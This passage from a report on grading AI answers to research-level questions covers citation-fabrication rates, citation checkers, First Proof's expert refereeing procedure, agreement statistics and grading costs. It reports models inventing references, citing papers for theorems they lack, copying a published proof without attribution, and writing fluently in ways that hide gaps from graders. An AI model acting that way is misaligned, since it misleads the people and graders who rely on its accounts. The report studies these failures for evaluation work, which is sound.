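The fabrication rate depends heavily on what information the model can access. Naser asked ten models for references in four fields, without web search, and looked for those references in three databases. The share that could not be confirmed ranged from 11.4% to 56.8% across the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, compared with 48.8% for its predecessor, Haiku 3.5.

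Models invent references less often when they can search the web. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked links from ten systems with web access and classed 3% to 13% of each system's links as invented. They counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no copy of the page, so a few may have been real pages that nobody archived. Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode, which writes long reports, had the highest rate, with about 15 invented links out of an average of 113 per report.

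The rate is lowest when the model only has to choose from a list. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), eleven models picked references from records supplied to them, and at most 1.2% of any model's citations were not on the list. Two of the models had also taken part in Naser's study:

| Model | From memory (Naser) | From a supplied list (*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*) |
|---|---|---|
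| GPT-5 mini | 11.4% | 0.22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 0.36% |

The newer Claude Opus 4.8 invented 0.09% of its references when given a list to cite from, and Gemini 3.1 Pro invented none. All these measurements predate the models released in autumn 2026. They count only references that don't exist, so they exclude real papers cited for something they don't contain.

### What automatic checks catch and miss

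An automatic citation checker looks for each reference in scholarly databases such as CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, describes a free tool that does this within seconds. Naser's checker took a median of 1.2 seconds per reference and gave each one a score out of 100:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Each component runs from 0 to 1, and a reference scoring 80 points or more counted as confirmed. By this formula, the computing education reference with four wrong authors would score 60 + 0 + 20 = 80 and pass.

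*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of AI survey papers, calls references that mix real and invented details "chimeric". Two of the chimeric references it found had the correct identifier for the paper they misdescribed, so a checker that relied on identifiers would have accepted them. Five others had titles so altered that a search did not lead to the real paper.

Checkers also raise false alarms. In *Testing Our Foundations*, manual checking confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented. A model with web search re-examined 75 references that Naser's checker had classed as invented and found that eight were real. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five checkers, which misread references, relied on incomplete records and gave inconsistent results. A real paper may also be missing from the databases because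 nobody has indexed it. A flag therefore justifies a manual check but is not enough to fail the answer.

Models can use a checker on their own work. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether links work, and the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links the tool had already rejected. But a working link shows only that the page exists. A model that replaces a dead link with a live one may have swapped an invented source for a real one that doesn't support the claim, which is harder for a grader to notice.

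Checking whether a reference supports a claim is much less reliable than checking whether the reference exists. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a guide to checking dissertations, recommends automatic checks for existence but only spot checks for support. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that finds the relevant passage in a cited paper and judges whether it supports the claim. The tool takes a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, and its verdicts on real manuscripts reached 71% agreement. It needs the full text, which is often behind a paywall. In CLINB, the automatic checks could not access up to half of the sources.

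Model graders don't reliably catch fabricated answers. Those in UQ, the benchmark of unanswered questions, passed some answers with invented references. A citation checker has nothing to look up when a model invents a mechanism or misuses a standard argument. In the tunnelling example, it would flag Marsh (2021), and a support checker might also flag Keller and Osei (2019). If the model replaced these with real papers that report the right measurements, the answer would pass both checks, even though a factor of 5.2 doesn't rule out tunnelling.

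## How is expert grading carried out?

Somebody trained in the field has to read the answer, because citation checkers cannot determine whether a "standard argument" holds. That person may still grade it wrongly, for example because they specialise in a neighbouring topic or interpret the grading scale differently from a colleague. Most of the procedure around expert grading exists to prevent such mistakes.

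One of the most practical recent descriptions of expert grading comes from outside science. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model that the information company Thomson Reuters built for law, tax and journalism. An appendix explains how the team gets experts to grade consistently, and offers the method as a template for any field. The advice is based on the team's experience. They don't compare grading with and without each step, so we don't know how much each step contributes.

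### Choosing the graders

The evaluator first has to define the specialism that each question needs, and "medicine" or "chemistry" is too broad. Chen and colleagues warn that an experienced cardiologist may not be competent in oncology. *ChemExplain* found a similar gap among chemists, one of whom scored far higher in his own domain than the group did on average. Graders from the wrong specialism pass mistakes they don't recognise, and when two of them disagree, neither can resolve the disagreement. Chen and colleagues therefore advise planning for scarce specialists before deciding the scope of the study. If no suitable grader is available for a question, it is better to leave it out, as Ansari and colleagues did with 14 of the 70 CritPt problems.

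Question writers often know who can judge the answers. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on research mathematics and asked each problem's author to suggest referees. But an author's close colleagues may expect the author's own approach and be slow to recognise a different one.

Someone with a doctorate knows their field but may still miss a flaw in a fluent answer. An evaluator can test candidate graders on answers whose correct grades are already known. Suppose the test contains ten wrong answers that read well, and a candidate must catch at least nine. A grader who normally misses 5% of wrong answers would pass 91% of the time, and one who misses 30% would pass 15% of the time. If the test had only three wrong answers and the candidate had to catch them all, the weaker grader would pass 34% of the time. The test also needs correct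 answers, or a candidate could pass by rejecting everything.

### Guidelines and a trial round

Two graders can agree about the chemistry and still give different grades if their instructions are vague. For example, the guidelines should state whether an answer passes if it reaches the right value by a derivation that doesn't support it. Ruan and others, cited by Chen and colleagues, analyzed the guidelines that language-technology researchers give to human graders and found at least one of eight kinds of fault in 77% of them. These faults include ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales and missing rules for borderline cases. Chen and colleagues recommend having a language model draft the guidelines, revising the draft by hand against the list of faults, and then having a model check for any that remain.

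Even clear guidelines need a trial, in which the graders each mark the same small batch alone, compare their grades and rewrite any instruction they understood differently. The batch should be varied and include many borderline cases, because graders would agree on easy answers even if the guidelines were poor. According to Chen and colleagues, skipping this trial is the most common cause of low agreement.

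### Grading blind and apart

Graders should not know which model wrote an answer. Someone who has read that a model tops the rankings may be more lenient about gaps in its argument. Removing the name helps, but models have recognisable writing styles. A grader who works out from one answer that the model labelled "Badger" is ChatGPT can then identify all its other answers, unless the evaluator reshuffles the labels between questions.

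At least two people should grade each answer, because even good experts overlook errors. If each grader misses 10% of fatal errors, and they miss them independently, both will miss only 1%. Specialists with the same training tend to miss the same errors, so the real figure will be higher. The graders also have to grade separately before they discuss the answer. Otherwise the more confident one may persuade the other, and their grades will no longer be independent.

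Graders should write down their reasons, because a second person can often check a reason much faster than the first person found it. One First Proof referee rejected a proof because of two inequalities about four-dimensional boxes. If you double every length, the left side of each inequality grows by a factor of 16 and the right side by a factor of 32, so the inequalities can't hold for boxes of every size. Anyone who knows the subject can confirm that in a minute, but if the referee had written only "reject", they would have had to check the whole proof.

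### Settling disagreements

The last step is adjudication, which turns conflicting grades into one verdict. Chen and colleagues send only the disputed answers back to the graders to discuss. If two graders still disagree, the decision goes to a neutral expert whom the evaluator appointed in advance. Chen and colleagues advise against a majority vote, in which two graders who overlooked an error would outvote the one who found it.

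*FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark for research in theoretical computer science, used a third expert from the start. Two experts each summarized a paper's main claim, and the third compared the summaries and selected the final version. The team discussed difficult cases and added recurring ambiguities to its manual.

The evaluator should measure agreement between graders before they discuss their grades. Agreement will be close to perfect afterwards, because the discussion is meant to produce it.

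### A test without graders

The organisers of First Proof ran its first round without such a procedure or any other formal grading. In February 2026 they published ten problems from their own research. They had solved the problems but not published the proofs, so no model could have seen them. Anyone could spend a week on the problems with any AI system, and mathematicians discussed the results on a message board. According to Moskowitz in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, AI systems together solved at least six of the ten, but the organisers found some of the solutions "nearly impossible to vet".

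Part of the reason is that nobody had the job of reading any particular solution. Only a few specialists can check a proof at this level, and a volunteer has little incentive to spend days on one that may be worthless. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

The organisers also could not tell how much people had helped the models. The rules prohibited mathematical input from humans, but *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* reports that OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier. A grader who has only the finished proof can't detect that kind of help.

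### The second batch

For the second batch, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited referees. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Castelvecchi (2026) calls this batch the first test to combine research-level problems, material absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

Mathematicians submitted problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert, one of the contributors, recalls about 20 candidates. A specialist refereed each human proof so that the organisers would not judge the AI systems against a faulty solution. The contributors also wrote down in advance what was new about their proof and how hard it had been to find. The organisers then tried the problems on several public models and selected ten that none of those models had solved. A score on this set is therefore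 a poor guide to how a model would do on an average research problem.

Four systems then had 24 hours to solve the ten problems without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a language model many times and have it check and improve its own work. ProofCouncil came from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Momus from Princeton. ProofCouncil returned nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, so there were 39 solutions to grade.

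Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June 2026. The organisers had replaced the names of the AI systems with those of animals such as Ocelot, Badger and Marmot, and only the editors knew which was which. Each solution went to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees could ask one another to clarify a point of mathematics but had to make their own judgements. Each wrote a report and chose one of four grades, modelled on those of mathematics journals:

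- Essentially flawless: any remaining objections concern style.
- Minor revisions: the solution has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- Major revisions: the strategy may work, but a flaw in carrying it out needs significant work.
- Reject: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The editors read the reports and gave each solution a single verdict. The top two grades counted as a pass.

Some referees were unsure where the line fell between minor and major revisions, which was also the line between passing and failing. The editors told them to imagine handing the solution to a mathematician who knew the area. The revisions were minor if the referee was confident that this person's correction would not need review. Referees could then predict what it would take to fix an error instead of answering the vaguer question of how serious it was. In one solution, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro credited a result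 to the wrong paper. The revisions were minor because anyone could correct this from the referees' comments. A referee of another solution estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite it, and the editors asked for major revisions.

The verdicts, which apply to models that were public in May 2026, came out as follows:

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
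|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The Princeton team reported that technical faults corrupted parts of its run, so Momus's score may understate its ability.

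The referees judged the mathematics itself as well as comparing the solutions with the human proofs. One problem starts with a set of weights that add up to 1 and keeps each weight with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the total kept is at least p with a probability of at least p. The human proof established this for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting the problem to a well-known conjecture. ProofCouncil missed the connection, but it proved the inequality for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of values that appeared to be new. It also found counterexamples for nearly every p above 1/3. A grader who only compared its result with the human one would have found a mismatch, but all three referees judged the mathematics correct and recommended minor revisions.

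### Where the referees differed

The published verdicts describe several disagreements. On one ProofCouncil solution, one referee asked for minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. The other considered the solution essentially flawless because, although its description of its own strategy was "at best misleading", the proof did not depend on that description.

Referees also debated whether to reject a ProofCouncil solution about matroids, structures that generalise independence in algebra. The solution relied on a "fact" attributed to the literature, but one of the cited papers proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, but agreed that proving it would take substantial work. The editors rejected the solution. In a third case, one referee placed a ChatGPT solution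 between major revisions and rejection.

None of these three disagreements affected whether a solution passed. Others may have been closer to the pass mark, since Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil's score as "six or seven" and attributes the uncertainty to borderline answers.

A bigger weakness was that one scale had to cover correctness, writing and honesty about sources. The referees had instructions not to grade a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about Möbius bands followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, in places line by line, and reused its labels, but did not cite it. A journal would probably have rejected the solution at once, but it received the same grade as solutions with small mathematical errors. A similar solution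 cited other papers on the subject but not Schwartz's, and its referee wrote that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not [cited]". The referee was evidently Schwartz, who had also set the problem.

### What the referees complained about

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI systems tended to cover routine steps in meticulous detail and rush through the hard ones. One solution explained that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. Another spent pages on easy material, then gave the crucial step a vague paragraph that mentioned standard arguments and cited important works unrelated to the claim. This could mislead a non-expert grader, who can follow the easy steps and may assume the rest is equally careful.

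The referees found missing or faulty citations in more than half of the solutions. In the most blatant case, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a paper by Larry Guth for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had been asked to prove, then deduced the answer in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem, and Guth had set the problem. On another problem, Momus invented a definition of the central concept and cited a paper that appeared before anyone had defined the concept in that setting.

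Other errors were much harder to see. One problem asked whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run pattern. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly identified the key point, showing that a certain property held from every starting position. But it then cited a result that guarantees the property only from "almost every" starting position, a mathematical term that allows exceptions. Ruling out those exceptions was the difficult part. The editors remarked that a non-expert would have trouble finding this error. All three referees recommended rejection.

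### How much work it took

Thirty people working for two days is 60 expert-days, or about 1.5 per solution. Each solution had two or three reports, so a report took at most three quarters of a day on average. These figures are upper limits on time at the meeting, because some referees may have finished early. They exclude the time of the editors, who worked on the verdicts until 8 June, and of the specialists who had refereed the human proofs.

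Even correct solutions could take hours to decipher. Abouzaid told Moskowitz that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, described the referees' work to Scientific American as "kind of a painful, thankless task". The referees received modest research funding for it.

### The third batch

First Proof repeated the exercise in October 2026 with five AI systems, ten new problems and 30 reviewers, who met at Carnegie Mellon University. The human proofs could now be up to 12 pages long. The reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof with borrowed ideas no longer had to get the same grade as a slightly flawed one.

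Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1. Wrong solutions could lose points, while blank ones and admitted partial results scored zero. A submission counted as correct if its referees' scores averaged at least 0.5. If a wrong proof scores −1 and a correct one scores 1, an AI system gains on average by submitting a proof only when the proof is more likely to be right than wrong. This corresponds to a threshold of 50% in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Siege, a system that Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted nothing for five of the problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

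| System | Correct solutions, out of ten problems |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege | 3 |
| Humanize | 0 |

These counts don't include the penalties, so Siege gets no credit for withholding solutions. Three of the five solutions it submitted were correct. Humanize, which ran on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, made major errors in every solution.

Separate scores also showed that the writing lagged behind the mathematics. First Proof (2026) reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition. ProofCouncil's rise from six correct solutions to nine may not reflect progress since June. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the scoring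 had changed.

### Proofs that a computer can check

AI systems were also solving problems that no human had solved. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list several results from summer 2026, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude Fable 5 in July. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. OpenAI itself counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14.

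About 42% of the OpenAI results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Refereeing the remaining 216 or so at First Proof's rate of 1.5 expert-days each would take more than 300 expert-days. The actual time would probably be longer, because the First Proof problems had short human solutions.

Lean changes what experts have to read but does not remove the need for them. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) distinguishes five questions that journals implicitly ask a referee, including whether a proof is correct and whether its exposition is adequate. A proof assistant such as Lean can settle correctness and part of one other question. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem, and nobody had yet done so for the OpenAI results when Leech and colleagues wrote about them. In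 one case that *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* describes, Lean certified a statement that many mathematicians consider the central problem of number theory before anyone had a complete human-readable proof. Mathematicians had agreed on the formal statement in advance and afterwards confirmed that it was the one proved.

### From mathematics to empirical science

Most of First Proof's procedure would work just as well for chemistry or biology. Graders in those fields also need expertise in the right specialty and a clear pass mark, and they also see answers that present routine steps fluently and cite irrelevant work.

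The main difference is that a mathematical proof should contain, or cite, everything needed to check it, so a specialist with enough time can judge it without running experiments or analysing data. In the tunnelling example from the previous section, a chemist could see at once that a factor of 5.2 doesn't rule out tunnelling. But if nobody had measured the factor for the iron catalyst, the chemist could not tell whether 5.2 was correct. The scientists who audited Kosmos had to run their own data analyses for the same reason.

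Science graders need a way to record that an argument is sound but its conclusion depends on a measurement nobody has made. If the only options are "correct" and "incorrect", two graders who agree about the science may still grade such an answer differently, one passing it because it is plausible and the other failing it because it is unproven.

The test for minor revisions also becomes stricter. A mathematician can often see how to fill a gap in a proof before writing out the details. If a biological argument lacks a control experiment, a competent biologist will know how to run it but not how it will turn out. The result might overturn the conclusion, so somebody would have to review the corrected answer, which would make the revisions major by First Proof's test.

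An evaluator could avoid some of this difficulty by choosing problems whose answers are known but unpublished, as First Proof did with mathematical proofs. Laboratories have finished experiments that they have not yet published. If the evaluator asked for the results of those experiments, graders could check the answers against a measurement that the models could not have read.

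## How far do expert graders agree, and how often are they wrong?

The First Proof referees sometimes disagreed about a solution, but two or three opinions on each of 39 solutions are too few to show how often experts disagree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected far more opinions by asking 45 scientists to judge peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' own reviewers wrote some of the reviews, and three AI models from late 2025 wrote the others.

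The researchers divided the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms. A scientist from the paper's subfield judged whether each criticism was correct and, if so, how significant it was. If it was at least marginally significant, the scientist also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The scientists produced 109 assessments in 469 hours.

A second scientist independently assessed 27 of the papers, so 908 criticisms have two verdicts on correctness. The last column of the table gives Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa.

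| Question | Criticisms judged twice | Same verdict | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it (three levels)? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is there enough evidence for it? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The scientists agreed least about significance, which is partly a matter of taste, but correctness isn't always easier to agree on. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored AI-generated research ideas and disagreed most about whether the ideas were sound, perhaps because nobody had tested them yet.

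The two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.28. The published figures imply that both accepted 743 of the 908 criticisms, both rejected 36, and they split on 129. When one scientist accepted a criticism, the other did too 92% of the time, but when one rejected a criticism, the other did so only 36% of the time. They agreed often because most of the criticisms were correct, but they usually disagreed about which ones were wrong.

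Kappa is low for the same reason. Each scientist accepted about 89% of the criticisms, so by chance they would have agreed on 0.89² + 0.11², or about 80%, of them. AC1 puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 20%, so it counts much more of the scientists' agreement as beyond chance. Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every item gets the same verdict. But the 36% is more useful than either measure to an evaluator who wants to catch wrong answers.

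The scientists agreed more often about which criticisms were wrong when the criticisms came from AI models than when they came from human reviewers. Of the 67 AI criticisms that at least one scientist rejected, both rejected 25. Of the 98 human criticisms that at least one rejected, both rejected 11. One possible reason is that some of the models' mistakes were easy to confirm. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 faulted an air-pollution paper for not correcting a known bias, and a scientist replied with the line numbers of the correction.

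### Preferences and medical answers

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, asked experts to choose the better of two long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs. All 16 had at least a master's degree. The researchers did not match experts to subjects, but experts could decline a pair outside their expertise.

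Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three did so for 57.8% of the pairs of reports. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.428. Although raw agreement was lower than for correctness in the peer-review study, kappa was higher (0.428 versus 0.28) because chance agreement is only 50% when two reports are equally likely to win.

Kappa was 0.476 for science and technology and 0.348 for the arts. If chance agreement was 50% in both, two experts agreed on about 74% of the science pairs, only modestly more than the roughly 67% for arts pairs. Lv and colleagues deliberately made the pairs hard to judge by removing reports with obvious factual errors and keeping the best two for each question, so experts who disagreed may have been choosing between two good reports.

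Physicians have graded answers that are more clearly right or wrong. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked five models' answers to 200 exam-style questions. Each answer was a word or a short term, and the physicians could see a reference answer. Two physicians still disagreed about 15.9% of the answers, with an average kappa of 0.612.

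HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, has longer answers. Physicians decide whether an answer meets one criterion of a rubric, such as asking for missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Most cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Disagreement sets a lower limit on how often experts are wrong. If two graders give opposite verdicts on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them must be wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their disagreement rate.

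| What the experts judged | Disagreement | Lowest possible average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a criticism of a paper is correct | 14.2% | 7.1% |
| Whether a short medical answer is correct | 15.9% | 8.0% |
| Whether a health answer meets a criterion | 22.5% | About 11% |

The true error rates are probably higher, because two graders who agree can both be wrong. In the study by Philipp and colleagues, physicians differed from the majority of the other nine on an average of 11.7% of answers. This is a better estimate of one physician's error rate, if the majority was usually right.

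### Why experts disagree

Adding graders helps with some causes of disagreement and not with others. The made-up answer about hydrogen tunnelling, discussed earlier, can illustrate the difference.

If the question did not state a temperature, one chemist might pass the answer and another fail it without disagreeing about any chemistry, because tunnelling matters more at low temperatures. HealthBench provides evidence that vague questions have this effect. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases in which the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the uncertainty lay in medicine itself. More graders would show how many people read the question each way, but the evaluator would still have to rewrite it. Rewriting also has limits, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

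Vague criteria also lead graders to disagree. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), some of the worst disagreement between physicians was over plausible answers that left a follow-up plan or an emergency threshold implicit. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of just 0.17 between two human raters, one of them a non-expert, who judged whether questions in astronomy had been "substantially resolved". The instructions did not specify how sceptical a rater should be, a problem that adding more raters would not have fixed.

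Sometimes a grader has the wrong specialism. A chemist who does not work on isotope effects might accept the claim that a factor below 7 rules out tunnelling. Kim and colleagues describe a real case from particle physics, in which GPT-5.2 criticised a paper for publishing too little detail for others to reproduce the analysis. A specialist in the field called the criticism irrelevant, because CERN keeps that material internally and does not expect authors to share it. A physicist from another field might well have agreed with GPT-5.2, and two such physicists would have outvoted the specialist.

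Besides matching graders to questions, the evaluator should let them decline to grade an answer. The physicians in the German study could abstain if they lacked the expertise, and their median abstention rate rose from 2.7% for the easiest questions to 13.7% for the hardest. Borgohain and Mariathas found no benefit from matching physicians to cases in their specialty. But they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so their test could easily have missed a benefit.

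Experts can also disagree because the science is unsettled. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) worked with 12 specialists in high-temperature superconductors, which physicists still can't fully explain after four decades of research. Some of the panel's 67 questions had no agreed answer, so the graders scored whether a response presented the competing views. Physicists on opposite sides of a dispute may be able to agree on that, although the study does not report how often they did. Adding graders would show how the field is divided, but not which view is correct.

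Finally, a competent grader can overlook something, such as that a cited measurement was for manganese instead of iron. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that when teaching assistants disagreed about a student's proof, one of them had often missed an error. A grader may also judge the same work differently on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research by Jackson and others in which pathologists who examined the same borderline breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

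Slips are the one cause that more graders can largely cure, because two people seldom overlook the same thing.

### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose each of three graders gives the wrong verdict on a share e of answers, and their errors are independent. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3e²(1 − e), and the chance that all three are wrong is e³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

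3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

If three graders each misgrade 15% of answers (e = 0.15) and their errors are independent, their majority vote will be wrong on about 6% of answers (0.0675 − 0.00675).

The benefit shrinks if the graders share a misconception. Suppose they all misgrade 12 of every 100 answers because of the same mistaken belief, such as the rule about a factor of 7, and each independently misgrades three of the other 88. Each grader is still wrong 15% of the time, but the majority is now wrong 12.3% of the time.

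Persuasive wrong answers can do more damage, as the earlier example of a non-expert panel showed. Suppose that 20 of every 100 answers are wrong but so well written that each grader has a 70% chance of passing them. Each grader then makes, on average, 14 errors on those 20 answers, plus one on the other 80. The majority vote is wrong slightly more often than a single grader.

| Number of graders | Independent errors | Shared misconception | Persuasive wrong answers |
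|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 12.3% | 15.7% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 12.0% | 16.7% |
| 9 | 0.6% | 12.0% | 18.0% |

The German study allows a rough check on independence. Each physician differed from the majority on 11.7% of answers. If they had done so independently, two physicians would both have differed from it on about 1.4% of answers and agreed with each other on 79%. They actually agreed on 84%, which implies that both differed from the majority on nearly 4%. The physicians tended to differ from the majority on the same answers, so a vote would remove fewer errors than the formula predicts.

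Voting also discards some of the flaws that experts notice. Kim and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another reviewer's report on the same paper. If graders' criticisms overlap as little, only one of three may notice a fatal error, and the other two would outvote that person, as Chen and colleagues warn.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Experts who share a misconception can agree and all be wrong. Measures of agreement cannot reveal this because they do not use the correct answer.

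Some statistics are poor measures even of agreement. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that at least two of three experts gave the same answer to 92% of multiple-choice questions about cancer research papers, but Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was only 0.34. On a yes-or-no question, at least two of three graders always agree, even if they all answer at random.

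Settling a disagreement is not evidence of accuracy either. For most of their questions, Philipp and colleagues used two physicians and brought in a tenth, who resolved 91.6% of the answers on which the two had not reached a verdict. But a third vote breaks any tie unless the voter abstains, so the figure mainly shows how often the tenth physician was willing to answer.

To measure accuracy, an evaluator needs answers with known grades, like those in the screening test for candidate graders. Lv and colleagues had agreed verdicts for 5% of the pairs in every batch, and they paused and retrained any expert who matched fewer than 80% of those verdicts. The verdicts came from discussions among the researchers, so the check measured whether experts shared the researchers' judgement. In graduate-level science, an evaluator could do better by planting errors in correct solutions, because the right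 grade would then not depend on opinion.

### How disagreement hides differences between models

Grading errors shrink the gap between two models' scores even when they affect both models equally. If an expert misjudges 15% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones, models that answer 60% and 50% of questions correctly will score 57% and 50% on average.

A smaller gap takes more questions to detect. With perfect grading, the evaluator would need about 385 questions per model for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (at the 5% level, with separate questions for each model). With these experts, the evaluator would need about 790. If three experts with independent errors voted on each answer, about 500 questions would be enough, but the experts would have to give 1,500 verdicts per model instead of 790. Having one expert grade more questions is therefore a more efficient way to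 compare models, if enough good questions exist. Several graders are still useful when the evaluator needs to know whether a particular answer is correct.

Small expert studies can easily fail to show whether one AI system is better than another. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated analyses of lung cancer data by AI agents with and without added skills. The skills raised the average rating by 0.39 points, but the two experts' ratings of the same analysis differed by 0.67 points on average. Random differences of this size would largely cancel out over hundreds of analyses, but this study had a small sample, and its experts agreed no better than chance on overall quality.

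Agreement also depends on which models the evaluator compares. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that human graders agreed more when the systems were very different, but not when the comparison included only the best ones. Graders will therefore look more reliable in a trial with one strong and one weak model than they will be when the models are close in quality.

Differences in strictness do not cancel out if each expert grades only one model. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench verdicts to the physician, but that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often physicians pass an answer. Two physicians chosen at random would therefore typically differ by about seven points. If each graded a different model, two equally good models could appear seven points apart. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem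 by using an expert's score on a question only if that expert had graded every system's answer to it.

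## What does expert grading cost?

Having the same experts grade every model makes a comparison fairer, but it also means more work for them with each model. The cost of their time is

cost = questions × models × graders per answer × hours per grade × hourly rate

Suppose an evaluator tests four models on 200 questions and gives every answer to two experts, who earn $90 an hour and take 45 minutes per answer. The experts produce 1,600 grades in 1,200 hours, and the evaluator pays them

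200 × 4 × 2 × 0.75 × $90 = $108,000

The time per answer is the hardest of these numbers to predict. Forty-five minutes may be enough to grade a short answer against a reference. But the scientists in the peer-review study by Kim and colleagues averaged 4.3 hours per paper, and a First Proof report took up to three quarters of a day. At six hours per answer, the same evaluation would cost $864,000.

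### Recruitment, training and adjudication

The formula covers only the grading. To estimate the other costs, suppose the questions fall into five subfields with two graders each. The evaluator pays 20 candidates to take a screening test of 20 answers with known grades, and half pass. In a trial round, the ten graders each mark ten answers and spend two hours discussing them. In the main round, each pair disagrees on 15% of its share of the 800 answers, about as often as the scientists and physicians in the previous section did. Both graders discuss each of these 120 answers for half an hour, and a neutral expert spends 45 minutes on each of the 60 that they can't settle.

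| Work | Hours | Cost at $90 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | 1,200 | $108,000 |
| Screening | 300 | $27,000 |
| Trial round | 95 | $8,550 |
| Adjudication | 165 | $14,850 |
| Total | 1,760 | $158,400 |

The extra work raises the grading cost by almost half. Somebody also has to manage the project and prepare the answers for the screening test, and a company that supplies graders will charge a fee on top of their pay.

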